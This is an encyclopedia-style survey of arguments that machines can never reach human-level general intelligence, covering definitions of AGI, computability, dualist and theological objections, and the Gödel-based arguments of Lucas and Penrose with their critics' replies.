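# Can Machine Intelligence Be Ruled Out? Arguments That It Will Never Exist, and How Well They Hold

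## What the claim "machines will never be intelligent" says

The claim that machines will never be intelligent means that no machine, built by any method at any time, will have human-level general intelligence. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have defended it by arguing that thinking needs a soul, that it needs a living body, that it goes beyond anything a computer can calculate, or that mathematics cannot capture the processes behind it. Their opponents reply that the brain is a physical thing that thinks, and that no known law of nature prevents people from building another.

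The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Researchers contrast AGI with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A chess program, for example, cannot solve an algebra problem. Some people now say AGI is impossible, and others say it already exists. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of its new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. A month later two long-standing critics published a new defence of the view that AGI cannot exist.

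### Never, not soon, and not by this method

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) claims that AGI is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult". It calls this claim "modal and universal". The claim is modal because it concerns what can happen, and universal because it covers every machine anyone could ever build.

People often confuse the claim that machines will never be intelligent with weaker claims, such as that they won't be intelligent soon. In 2008, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that machine intelligence "might happen someday" but doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries. He could be right even if AGI arrived in 2300.

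Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that current algorithms lack something crucial to general intelligence. Their claim is most naturally read as "not by this method". Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that a pessimist may infer from such arguments that every digital approach will run into similar limits. Someone else may take the same arguments as advice on how to build AGI, for instance by combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules.

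The three claims need different evidence. Missed forecasts and slow progress bear on "not soon", and the failings of a particular kind of program bear on "not by this method". One working machine would refute "never", but failures could not prove it, however many there were. Landgrebe and Smith argue at length that the standard tests of AI models are defective, but grant that this does not prove their thesis, because such failures are "contingent and particular".

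### What would count as general intelligence

How much the "never" claim denies depends on the definition of AGI. An essayist in The Hinternet, an online magazine, first argued that AGI is impossible if it means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The examples involved knowledge closed to outsiders, such as one couple's private dialect or the secret rites of a healer in the mountains of Madagascar. After readers objected, the essayist conceded that defenders of AGI mean a system able in principle to *learn* any such task. Such a system could start with no knowledge of Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, as long as it could work out the sounds and grammar on first meeting them, as a human linguist would. No person meets the first definition, since nobody knows every language and every secret, so it is easy to argue that no machine could meet it. The more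 interesting "never" claim is that a machine could not learn as people learn.

Other definitions set different standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article in the Chinese business press, points out that this standard measures output at work and does not require consciousness, emotion or a human style of thought. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, in the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), argues that true AGI must also do physical work, which he calls the largest sector of the economy. A machine that could not do physical work might therefore meet most or all of OpenAI's definition but not Dettmers's.

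*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that one-sentence definitions of AGI fail. "Human-level" has no fixed reference, because people differ in ability, schooling and tools. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no program can solve. "Able to learn any task" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible tasks. Majumdar holds that a statement about AGI has a definite meaning only once the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how performance is measured, and the computing power, memory and time available. This requirement applies equally to claims that AGI is impossible and claims that it has arrived. People can't solve every problem or learn every task either, so a proof that no machine can solve every problem doesn't rule out human-level machine intelligence.

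The claim also depends on what "machine" means. When Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, the phrase sounded like a contradiction because people more or less defined machines as things that do not think. Under that definition, the claim is true but trivial. The philosopher John Searle, a critic of AI, was willing to call human bodies and brains machines, and in that sense thinking machines already exist. The dispute has substance only if "machine" means something that people design and build, whatever its materials.

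### Capability and consciousness

Capability is what a system can do, judged by its performance, whether or not it feels or understands anything. Consciousness is subjective experience. Campero and colleagues give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. A program that diagnosed illnesses better than any doctor would have that capability even if it had no subjective experience.

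Many well-known objections to machine minds concern consciousness alone. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness into three levels. Three objections concern what a digital system can do, in terms of inputs and outputs, four concern how it gets from input to output, and seven concern its physical make-up. Someone could accept any of the last eleven and still expect machines to match human performance. One of the physical objections holds that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a person would not be conscious, because consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. By hypothesis, the duplicate would still write the same letters and pass the same exams. Someone who argues that machines cannot feel must therefore also show that a task requires feeling before concluding that machines cannot do it.

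Campero and colleagues also grade objections by strength, separating those that would make digital consciousness unlikely from those that would make it strictly impossible. Arguments about capability need the same grading.

### Computation and substrate

Several of the arguments depend on what a computer can and cannot do. Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote, and businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. These clerks followed what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for such a method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it produces its result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and it requires no insight or ingenuity.

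In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine that does the clerk's work. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time. A finite list of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next, depending on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. To add two and three, the machine starts with a tape that has two strokes, a blank square and three more strokes. The head moves right to the blank, writes a stroke there, continues to the end of the row and erases the last stroke, which leaves five strokes.

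Something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out in a finite number of steps. All possible programs can be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can hold all the real numbers. So there are real numbers whose digits no program generates, and these are not computable.

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. Almost all logicians accept it, but they complain that others misread it. The thesis concerns a person working by rote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that it implies nothing about the limits of machines in general. It also doesn't imply that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does. That conclusion would require something like the physical Church–Turing thesis, the stronger and unproven claim that a universal computer can simulate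 every finite physical process.

Logicians have described imaginary machines that can settle questions no ordinary Turing machine can. An accelerating Turing machine, for example, performs each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in two units of time (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Nobody knows how to build one. But a "never" claim covers every possible machine, so it can't rest only on a proof about Turing machines and whatever they can imitate.

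A substrate is the physical material and organisation in which a process runs. An abacus adds two and three by sliding beads along a wire, while a silicon chip turns voltage patterns that stand for the binary numbers 10 and 11 into a pattern that stands for 101. Beads and voltages have almost nothing in common physically, but both devices produce five because their steps correspond.

Substrate independence is the thesis that mental capacities also work this way, depending on the pattern of causes and effects and not on the material that carries it. On this view, the same mind could exist in neurons or in silicon, just as the same software runs on different hardware (*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, 2025). The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early argument for a closely related thesis in 1967. He argued that mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their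 nervous systems differ greatly, so pain is unlikely to be one particular physical and chemical state. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures called mushroom bodies in bees.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that philosophers have recently begun to attack the premise that one mental kind occurs in many physical kinds. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence is "not strictly substrate-independent", because the material determines how much energy each operation uses and so limits how intelligent a system can be. This argument concerns energy use and degree of intelligence. Similarly, an abacus is impractical for forecasting the weather, but that doesn't mean arithmetic requires silicon. Examples from arithmetic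 cannot settle the harder question of whether thinking is like addition in this respect.

### Kinds of impossibility

"Impossible" covers several conditions, and they differ in how long they last.

Something is logically impossible if supposing it leads to a contradiction. The standard example in computing is the halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program would eventually stop on any given input. A programmer could then use H to write a second program, D, which takes a program's text as input and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops. When given its own text, D stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist, however fast the computer or skilled the programmer.

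Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with the laws of nature. A perpetual motion machine is logically possible, but it would violate the laws of thermodynamics, so we can be as confident that nobody will build one as we are in those laws.

Practical impossibility depends on resources. A logician can check whether a formula is true in every case by writing a table with one row for each combination of true and false. A formula with *n* variables needs 2ⁿ rows. At 300 variables that makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The method is sound, but nobody will ever finish the table. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when every method of solving it needs resources that grow out of reach in this way. Showing that the obvious method is hopeless is not enough, since a shortcut may exist.

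Dettmers's case against AGI is practical. He argues that moving data around a chip takes a growing amount of resources relative to calculating with it, that the processors behind AI reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that steady progress now needs exponentially growing resources. If he is right, one way of reaching AGI will fail. But the limits he describes apply mostly to present chips, designs and affordable budgets. He also treats the brain as a physical information processor, so he concedes that a physical system can support human-level intelligence on a modest amount of energy.

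People can also mistake ignorance for impossibility. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, separates an "Epistemic Cannot" (no known method will do it) from a "Logical Cannot" (no method could). His comparison is with calculus, which our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined but their descendants invented. A "never" claim needs an impossibility that holds for all future time. That can come from logic or physics, but not from a limited budget or a gap in present knowledge, unless something further shows that the gap will stay open.

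### The common form of the arguments

Most arguments for the "never" claim share one skeleton:

1. Intelligence requires X.
2. No machine can have X.
3. Therefore no machine can be intelligent.

X may be a soul, a living body, an insight beyond calculation or a structure that resists mathematics. The form is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, and all the disagreement falls on the premises. Three questions test them:

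- Is X real?
- Does capability need X?
- Is X out of reach for every machine, or only for today's computers?

Whether X exists matters most when X is a soul or an undiscovered process in the brain. When X clearly exists, as bodies do, the argument depends on whether intelligence needs it. For example, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that intelligence needs grounding, roughly a connection between symbols and what they stand for, but denies that it needs a body. In Rapaport's terms, one system simulates another if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. An abacus simulates a chip's addition without emulating it. Something may be necessary for thinking the way people do, and so for emulating a person, but not for matching what people can do.

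An argument against machine intelligence may rule out only some kinds of machine. Consider tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot put fully into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If no text contains it, a system that learns only from text will miss it, but this does not show that a robot that learns by practice would miss it too.

X must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. "Intelligence requires understanding" sounds obvious when understanding means using ideas correctly in new situations, but "no machine can understand" sounds plausible when it means a felt grasp of meaning. If the word changes meaning in this way, the two claims together don't show that machines can't be intelligent.

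Some authors reject the search for a single missing ingredient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) replaces it with twenty-three constraints in eight clusters, none of them reducible to the others. A longer list gives a builder more requirements to meet, but it shows that machines will never be intelligent only if at least one requirement is real, necessary for intelligence and impossible for any machine to meet.

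### The main positions

Five positions deny that machines can have intelligence, or some part of what people mean by it, and one opposes them.

- Thought belongs to a non-physical mind, which no arrangement of matter can supply; Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, writing against the hope of building such a mind, calls AGI an idol and a fraud.
- Human understanding goes beyond computation, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 in a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes in order to dispute it: people can see the truth of certain statements that a consistent formal system cannot prove.
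- Intelligence needs a living body with needs of its own and a world to cope with.
- Machines may come to act as intelligently as people do, but they will never understand or feel anything.
- Mathematics cannot model the processes that produce intelligence, and no machine can learn them from data, which is Landgrebe and Smith's position.
- Against all of these, many scientists and philosophers hold that the brain is a physical system, that nothing in physics reserves its abilities for living tissue, and that machine intelligence is therefore possible in principle, however long it takes.

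## The view that thought needs a non-physical mind

Dualism is the view that the mind is not physical and is distinct from the body and brain. Religious dualists usually call this non-physical mind the soul. Idealists go further and hold that mind is the basic reality and matter depends on it. Some dualists and some idealists conclude that no machine can think.

### Descartes's two tests

The French philosopher René Descartes gave the best-known version of the argument in *Discourse on the method* in 1637. He thought that most of what living bodies do is mechanical. He compared the heartbeat to the motion of a clock, and claimed that nobody could tell a machine with an ape's organs and outward form from a real ape. But he thought people could use two tests to tell a machine in the shape of a person from a real person.

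One of Descartes's tests was conversation. He allowed that a machine might utter words that fit the situation. It might ask what we want when we touch it in one place and cry out in pain when we touch it in another. But it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent person can. He did not attribute this inability to missing organs, because magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot converse, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood.

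The other test was whether a machine could act well in all the situations of life. It might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Excelling at one task did not prove that a machine had knowledge, since a clock keeps time better than any person.

Descartes expected failure in both cases for the same reason. He held that reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a mechanical organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough arrangements for all the situations of life. In his time, the phrase meant too unlikely to take seriously, not contradictory. He concluded that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it specially.

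The weak step is the premise that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. Turing (1950) pointed out that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves through distinct states, given the right program, so nobody has to build a new mechanism for each task. Descartes could answer that somebody must still write a program for every situation. Dembski makes a modern version of this argument. He observes that a chess program does not play Minecraft, and that combining several game programs brings nobody closer to a machine that can learn any game. This is a fair criticism of programs written task by task, but it has less force against a system that learns. The engineers who train a language model do not write its replies, and it can answer sentences that nobody has written before.

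### What modern writers deny to machines

Present-day versions differ widely on what machines lack. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It also says AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass those of people. The note reports others' hopes and fears about AGI and does not call it impossible. It objects that AI researchers define intelligence by performance alone, whereas human intelligence belongs to the whole person and includes moral judgement, love and openness to truth.

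Unlike Descartes, the note teaches that spirit and matter in a person form a single nature, and that the human spirit does not normally know anything without the body. So it often explains what AI lacks in terms of a body and a personal history, and only partly in terms of an immaterial soul. Some of its denials are open to revision. It says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, but it states without qualification that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which followed in May, gives its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

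Robert Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas, denies much more. In *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable* (2022), he argues that computers can only follow algorithms (step-by-step procedures) and that felt experience is not algorithmic. His example is biting into a lemon. No description, however complete, can convey the taste to a man born without taste or smell, and Marks infers that nobody can write software that has the experience. He concludes that AI will never replace lawyers, physicians, military strategists or design engineers. Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2022) quotes his longer list of what no machine will duplicate, including compassion, grief, creativity and understanding.

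The lemon example does not support so broad a conclusion. A description fails to give the man the taste of lemon, but an operation that gave him working taste organs might succeed. Even if words cannot convey an experience, it does not follow that nobody could build something that has it. The example also does not connect tasting lemons with drafting a contract. Marks says that legal work takes understanding and creativity, but the example shows only that sensation is hard to describe.

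Marks (2026) compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. Mathematicians have proved that impossibility, but Marks supports his claim that mind exceeds the brain with a different kind of evidence, including near-death experiences and what he calls the immortality of abstraction. He also says his arguments echo those of the physicist Roger Penrose, who reasons from mathematical logic rather than from the soul.

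Dembski makes the most sweeping claim, that AGI is "inherently unattainable" because the human mind is not a mechanism. He argues that creative thought depends on information from outside the thinker, which he compares to the messages of an oracle. His main example is the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who spent fifteen days on a problem, left on a geological excursion, and saw a key connection as he stepped onto an omnibus. Dembski admits that his opponents will attribute this to unconscious work in the brain. Poincaré's story fits both explanations equally well, because the idea would seem to arrive from nowhere in either case.

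Dembski adds that language models degrade when they train on their own output, and infers that they will always need people as their oracles. But a machine can also get the outside information it needs from a camera, a laboratory instrument or a program that checks proofs.

Federico Faggin, the physicist who designed the first commercial microprocessor, holds an idealist view. In an interview with Thought Economics, he says people are conscious fields that use bodies as instruments. He denies that computers have genuine understanding or creativity, because an engineer could in principle trace every step that led to an output. Yet he concludes in his book, as quoted in Beshara Magazine, that "everything in the universe must be conscious". If so, a silicon chip consists of conscious parts just as a brain does, and Faggin needs another reason why the chip as a whole does not understand.

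### How a non-physical mind could move a body

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a material body, a question philosophers call the interaction problem. Descartes held that mind and body meet at the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. Dembski, who agrees with him that the mind is not mechanical, concedes that naming the gland did nothing to solve the problem. A dualist can reply that every explanation eventually relies on something unexplained. Physicists can state how strongly opposite charges attract without explaining why charge exists, and the influence of mind on matter may be basic in the same way.

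A harder objection comes from the causal closure of physics, the thesis that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a woman types a sentence, her fingers move because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves carry signals to them, and the signals start with activity in her brain. If each of these steps has a complete physical cause, a non-physical mind has nothing left to do. Closure is a generalisation from the success of physics and physiology, and nobody has traced every event in a living brain. A dualist may therefore reject it, but must then expect the matter in brains to behave in ways that the known laws do not predict.

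The "never" claim therefore faces a dilemma. If the non-physical mind affects behaviour, it should leave measurable traces in the brain, and no experiment has established any. If it does not affect behaviour, physical causes alone produce everything people say and do. An artificial system with the same physical causes would then speak and act as well as a person, whether or not it had an inner life.

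Some dualists and idealists appeal to quantum physics, which in general predicts only the probabilities of events. Dembski argues that this leaves room for information from "transcendent sources". He compares a person to a radio, which plays a symphony without composing it. In *Hard Problem and Free Will*, D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) propose that conscious experience is a quantum state as its owner feels it from within, and that the unpredictable outcome of a quantum process is an act of free will. They also suggest experimental tests, such as estimating how many quantum bits an experience involves.

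The quantum proposal faces the same dilemma. Quantum theory fixes the odds for whole patterns of events as well as for single ones. If a mind steered events in a brain so that a sensible sentence came out more often than the theory allows, the mind would be changing the physics. If the odds stay as the theory gives them, intelligent speech is exactly as likely as it would be with no mind steering. Quantum events also occur in all matter, and engineers already build devices that draw random numbers from them, so a machine could be open to outside influence in the same way that Dembski claims the brain is. He replies that organisms are not mechanisms, but the indeterminacy he appeals to is not unique to organisms.

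### Who says a machine could not have a soul?

The theological objection, as Turing called it, holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, and that therefore no animal or machine can think. Turing rejected all of it but answered in theological terms. He said the objection places a serious limit on God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, perhaps along with a mutation that improved its brain enough to serve one. He applied the same reasoning to machines. People who built a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children, since both would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

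The objection is that God has not given machines souls, but as the reply shows, the "never" claim needs the stronger premise that God could not. Descartes's account makes that premise hard to defend. He describes the human body as a machine made by God, and imagines God first forming one without a rational soul, then creating a soul and joining it to the body. On that account, every living person is a machine with a soul.

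Faggin makes a similar allowance. In the Thought Economics interview, he says that a computer would become conscious if a conscious field could control it directly, though only as the field's instrument. He also accepts that a quantum computer would be briefly conscious while its quantum state lasts. These statements rule out understanding in ordinary computers, but not in a different kind of machine.

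A believer can still hold that God will never choose to give a soul to a machine. This claim about God's intentions rests on scripture or church teaching, so people who do not accept those authorities have no reason to accept it, and engineers could not test it. Turing was unimpressed by theological arguments, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus. The objection still has some defenders. *God, souls, and Turing* argues that it is stronger than Turing and most later writers have thought.

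### Dualism without the "never" claim

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects materialism about consciousness but accepts that machines can match human intelligence. His "hard problem" is to explain why brain activity comes with any experience at all. According to D'Ariano and Faggin, he suggests that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, tied to physical processes by its own principles, which do not interfere with physical laws. On this view, closure holds, and physics accounts for everything people do.

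Chalmers's best-known thought experiment concerns a "zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no inner experience. Many dualists use the possibility of zombies to argue that consciousness is more than physical. But a zombie would by definition perform as well as a person, so the argument gives dualists no reason to doubt that people could build intelligent machines.

### Machines that pass the language test

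Machines now give varied and fitting answers to whatever people say to them, which Descartes said no machine could do. Even the Vatican accepts that people can no longer assume they will know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Descartes's test of action is wider, because it covers everything people do with their hands as well as their words. But he gave the same reason for both predictions, that a machine would need a separate part for each thing it says or does, and the success of conversing machines shows that this reason was wrong.

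Scholars disagree about how much this weakens Descartes's argument. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine* reports the common criticism that he severely underestimated what machines can imitate, but disputes the reading of his two tests that the criticism relies on. If the usual reading is right, a present-day follower of Descartes must either accept that some machines have reason or stop treating fluent speech as a sign of it.

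Most modern dualists would give up Descartes's sign and say that the test measured output but missed what lies behind it, such as the experience of meaning something or a person's whole relation to the world. The Vatican makes this criticism of Turing's test, which it says judges responses "regardless of how those responses are generated". This position is coherent, but it gives up the evidence that was supposed to show a limit on capability. Descartes claimed that machines would fail at something anyone could observe, whereas a dualist who says that machines may speak perfectly and still not think is making a claim about consciousness.

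The dualist must also explain how we know that other people think, since we learn their thoughts largely through what they say and do. Turing argued that, by the standard of critics who demanded proof of feeling, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. The dualist can reasonably reply that other people have bodies like ours and come into the world as we do, which gives us grounds besides speech for believing that they have minds like ours. We lack those grounds for a machine made of different material and with a different history. This justifies doubt about the machine's inner life, but it does not show that the machine has none.

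Dembski instead denies that the machine's performance is its own. He predicts that AI will never reach AGI but that people will come to believe it has, while humans are controlling it from behind the scenes. If he means that people secretly supply the answers, investigators can check this, because an audit of the system should find them. If he means only that the machine learned from human writing, the same is true of every educated person.

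## The view that human understanding goes beyond computation

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about the limits of formal mathematics. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have argued from these theorems that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Their argument does not assume that people have souls, and Penrose has proposed a physical process in the brain that would explain the ability.

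### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough that a computer could check every derivation. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms concern the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. One axiom is that zero does not come after any number. A system is consistent if its axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

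Gödel's first incompleteness theorem covers every formal system that is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic. For each such system there is an arithmetical statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's own proof needed slightly more than consistency, and J. B. Rosser later removed the extra condition.)

Gödel gave every formula and derivation a code number, so that facts about what a system F can derive became facts about numbers. He then built an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot derive it. If F did derive G(F), that derivation could be checked within F, so F would also prove that G(F) is derivable. This contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not derive G(F), so G(F) is true.

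The second incompleteness theorem states that if F is consistent, it cannot derive Con(F), the sentence that expresses in arithmetic that no derivation in F ends in a contradiction.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem would fail if any of its conditions were dropped. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, but they are too weak for the arithmetic of whole numbers. The set of all true arithmetical statements is complete and consistent, but no program can list it.

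*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a sequence of formal systems in which each system proves a sentence that the one before it cannot. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, claimed that Gödel's theorem proves that minds cannot be explained as machines. His argument runs as follows:

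1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. For any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is therefore a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so minds are essentially different from machines.

Turing had proved a related theorem that is easier to follow and applies directly to Turing machines. Lucas (2003) explains in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that he chose Gödel's theorem because it gave him "something more", a sentence that the machine cannot prove but that, according to Lucas, we can recognise as true.

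Penrose (1996) recalls learning Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Until then his view of the mind had been close to what people now call strong AI, and he had worried that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. He took the theorem to show that people can go beyond any set of rules they trust. He published his own argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and refined it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

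The 1994 book works with computations that never stop. A search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers is an example, and a mathematician can prove that it will run for ever. Penrose's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Suppose mathematicians establish such facts by following a program A. Given a computation, A stops if it establishes that the computation runs for ever. Otherwise A keeps going.
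2. Suppose mathematicians also know that A is sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong.
3. By a construction like the one for the halting problem, there is a computation C that goes through the same steps as A does when A examines C.
4. If A stopped on C, its verdict would be that C runs for ever. But C would have stopped too, so the verdict would be wrong. Since A is sound, A never stops on C, and C runs for ever.
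5. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they know that C runs for ever. A can never reach that verdict.
6. So mathematicians do not use A, or any other program that they can know to be sound.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion, and Penrose remarks that none of the nine commentators he was answering disputed it. They disagreed with him about the remaining possibility, that mathematicians might follow a sound program that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose finds this far-fetched, while Chalmers thinks it is what we should expect if the mind is a computer.

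### What we know about a machine's Gödel sentence

The disputed step in Lucas's argument is the claim that we can see that the machine's Gödel sentence, G(F), is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this too, as Chalmers points out. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent.

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, but this gives them no advantage over machines in general, since a computer working in second-order arithmetic can prove this. Lucas's argument requires people to recognise that the particular system matching their own abilities is consistent. That system might be as complex as a human brain, and Chalmers sees no reason to think that anyone could study it and tell whether it is consistent.

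Koellner shows that it can be hard to tell whether even a short list of axioms is consistent. He adds the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain calculation never turns up a counterexample. If it is false, Peano Arithmetic can prove that a counterexample exists, and the enlarged system contradicts itself. If it is true, all the axioms are true and no contradiction can follow. So in 2018, when the hypothesis was still open, nobody knew whether this system was consistent.

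Penrose could reply that an idealised mathematician, with unlimited time, would eventually find out whether a given system is consistent. But the argument works only if idealised mathematicians can recognise the consistency of *every* consistent system. No program can do that, so anyone who assumes that these mathematicians can is already assuming that their understanding goes beyond computation.

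Gödel was more careful than Lucas. He concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. He believed the mind does surpass every machine, but did not think he had proved it. He wrote that if the mind were a machine, it would be "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

Later logicians made this possibility precise. Koellner describes a formal theory in which the idealised mind has very generous powers, including knowledge of logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt proved that the theory is still consistent with the mind's being a Turing machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that it is also consistent with the mind's *knowing* that it is one. The theory excludes only a mind that knows *which* Turing machine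 it is. Koellner suggests that Lucas and the early Penrose may have confused this result with the claim that the mind is not a machine at all.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use the same conditional in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, a paper on AI. They consider a system A that judges whether programs always stop. Using the construction from the halting problem, they write a program that runs for ever only if A judges that it always stops. If A never errs, it cannot give that verdict, so the program stops. People who trust A can therefore prove something that A cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, where "human-level" means able to solve every instance that a person can provably solve. They present this as a narrower result than Lucas's and Penrose's, because people's advantage comes from assuming that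 A is accurate. A different computer given the same assumption could reach the same conclusion.

### Mistakes, and programs nobody can read

Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection in 1950, before Lucas or Penrose wrote about it. He agreed that for any particular machine there are questions it cannot answer, but said that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. People also often give wrong answers. And a person who finds a question that one machine cannot answer has not beaten all machines, since another may answer it. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorems restrict consistent systems, so a machine that sometimes makes mistakes can escape them.

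Penrose answers that his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle, so it isn't affected by mistakes they can correct given time. He argues that calling mathematical reasoning unsound even in the ideal case would undermine all the science that depends on it. He also asks how mathematicians, if they are only computers, manage to approach an ideal that no computation captures.

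The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's theorem does not cover programs that can retract earlier assertions. Savelyev (2024), in *Incompleteness Theorems via Turing Category*, extends it to such reasoners. He models a mathematician who may withdraw assertions, and counts an assertion as settled if the mathematician never withdraws it. If the settled beliefs are consistent, in a sense slightly stronger than the usual one, and include standard set theory, then the mathematician cannot know both which program produces them and that they are consistent. So the ability to retract mistakes does not remove the limit altogether. But the limit is of the same kind that Koellner describes, and it allows for a mind that is a program but does not know which one.

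One of Savelyev's examples also suggests an answer to Penrose's question about the ideal. No program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. But a simple program can start with the answer "no" for each equation, test candidate solutions one after another, and change the answer to "yes" if one works. It eventually reaches the right answer for every equation, although in general nobody can tell when it has done so. A computer that can revise its answers can therefore approach an ideal that no computer could reach all at once.

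Putnam also objected to Penrose's claim that we could not be relying on rules whose soundness we cannot see. He imagined a program that simulates a mathematician's brain, printed in a book the size of the New York telephone directory. People could read any line and still not know whether everything the program proves is true. Chalmers made a similar point about neural networks. Logicians can convert any program that produces theorems into a system of axioms and rules, but for a brain or a large network, the resulting "rules" might be as complicated as the original.

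Penrose asks where such an unreadable program could have come from. He argues that natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for subtle questions beyond standard set theory, because such questions played no part in our remote ancestors' survival. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. His critics can give a similar explanation without assuming that the ability is non-computational. Selection may have favoured a general ability to learn and reason, and advanced mathematics may be a by-product of it.

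He also argues that even if we could not understand the finished robot, we could know the methods used to build it, such as neural networks and simulated evolution, and use them to construct the formal system behind its mathematics. This is a better reply, because engineers do know how they train their networks. But the argument requires us to know that every mathematical claim the robot will ever settle on is true, and knowing how its network learned is far from enough to establish that.

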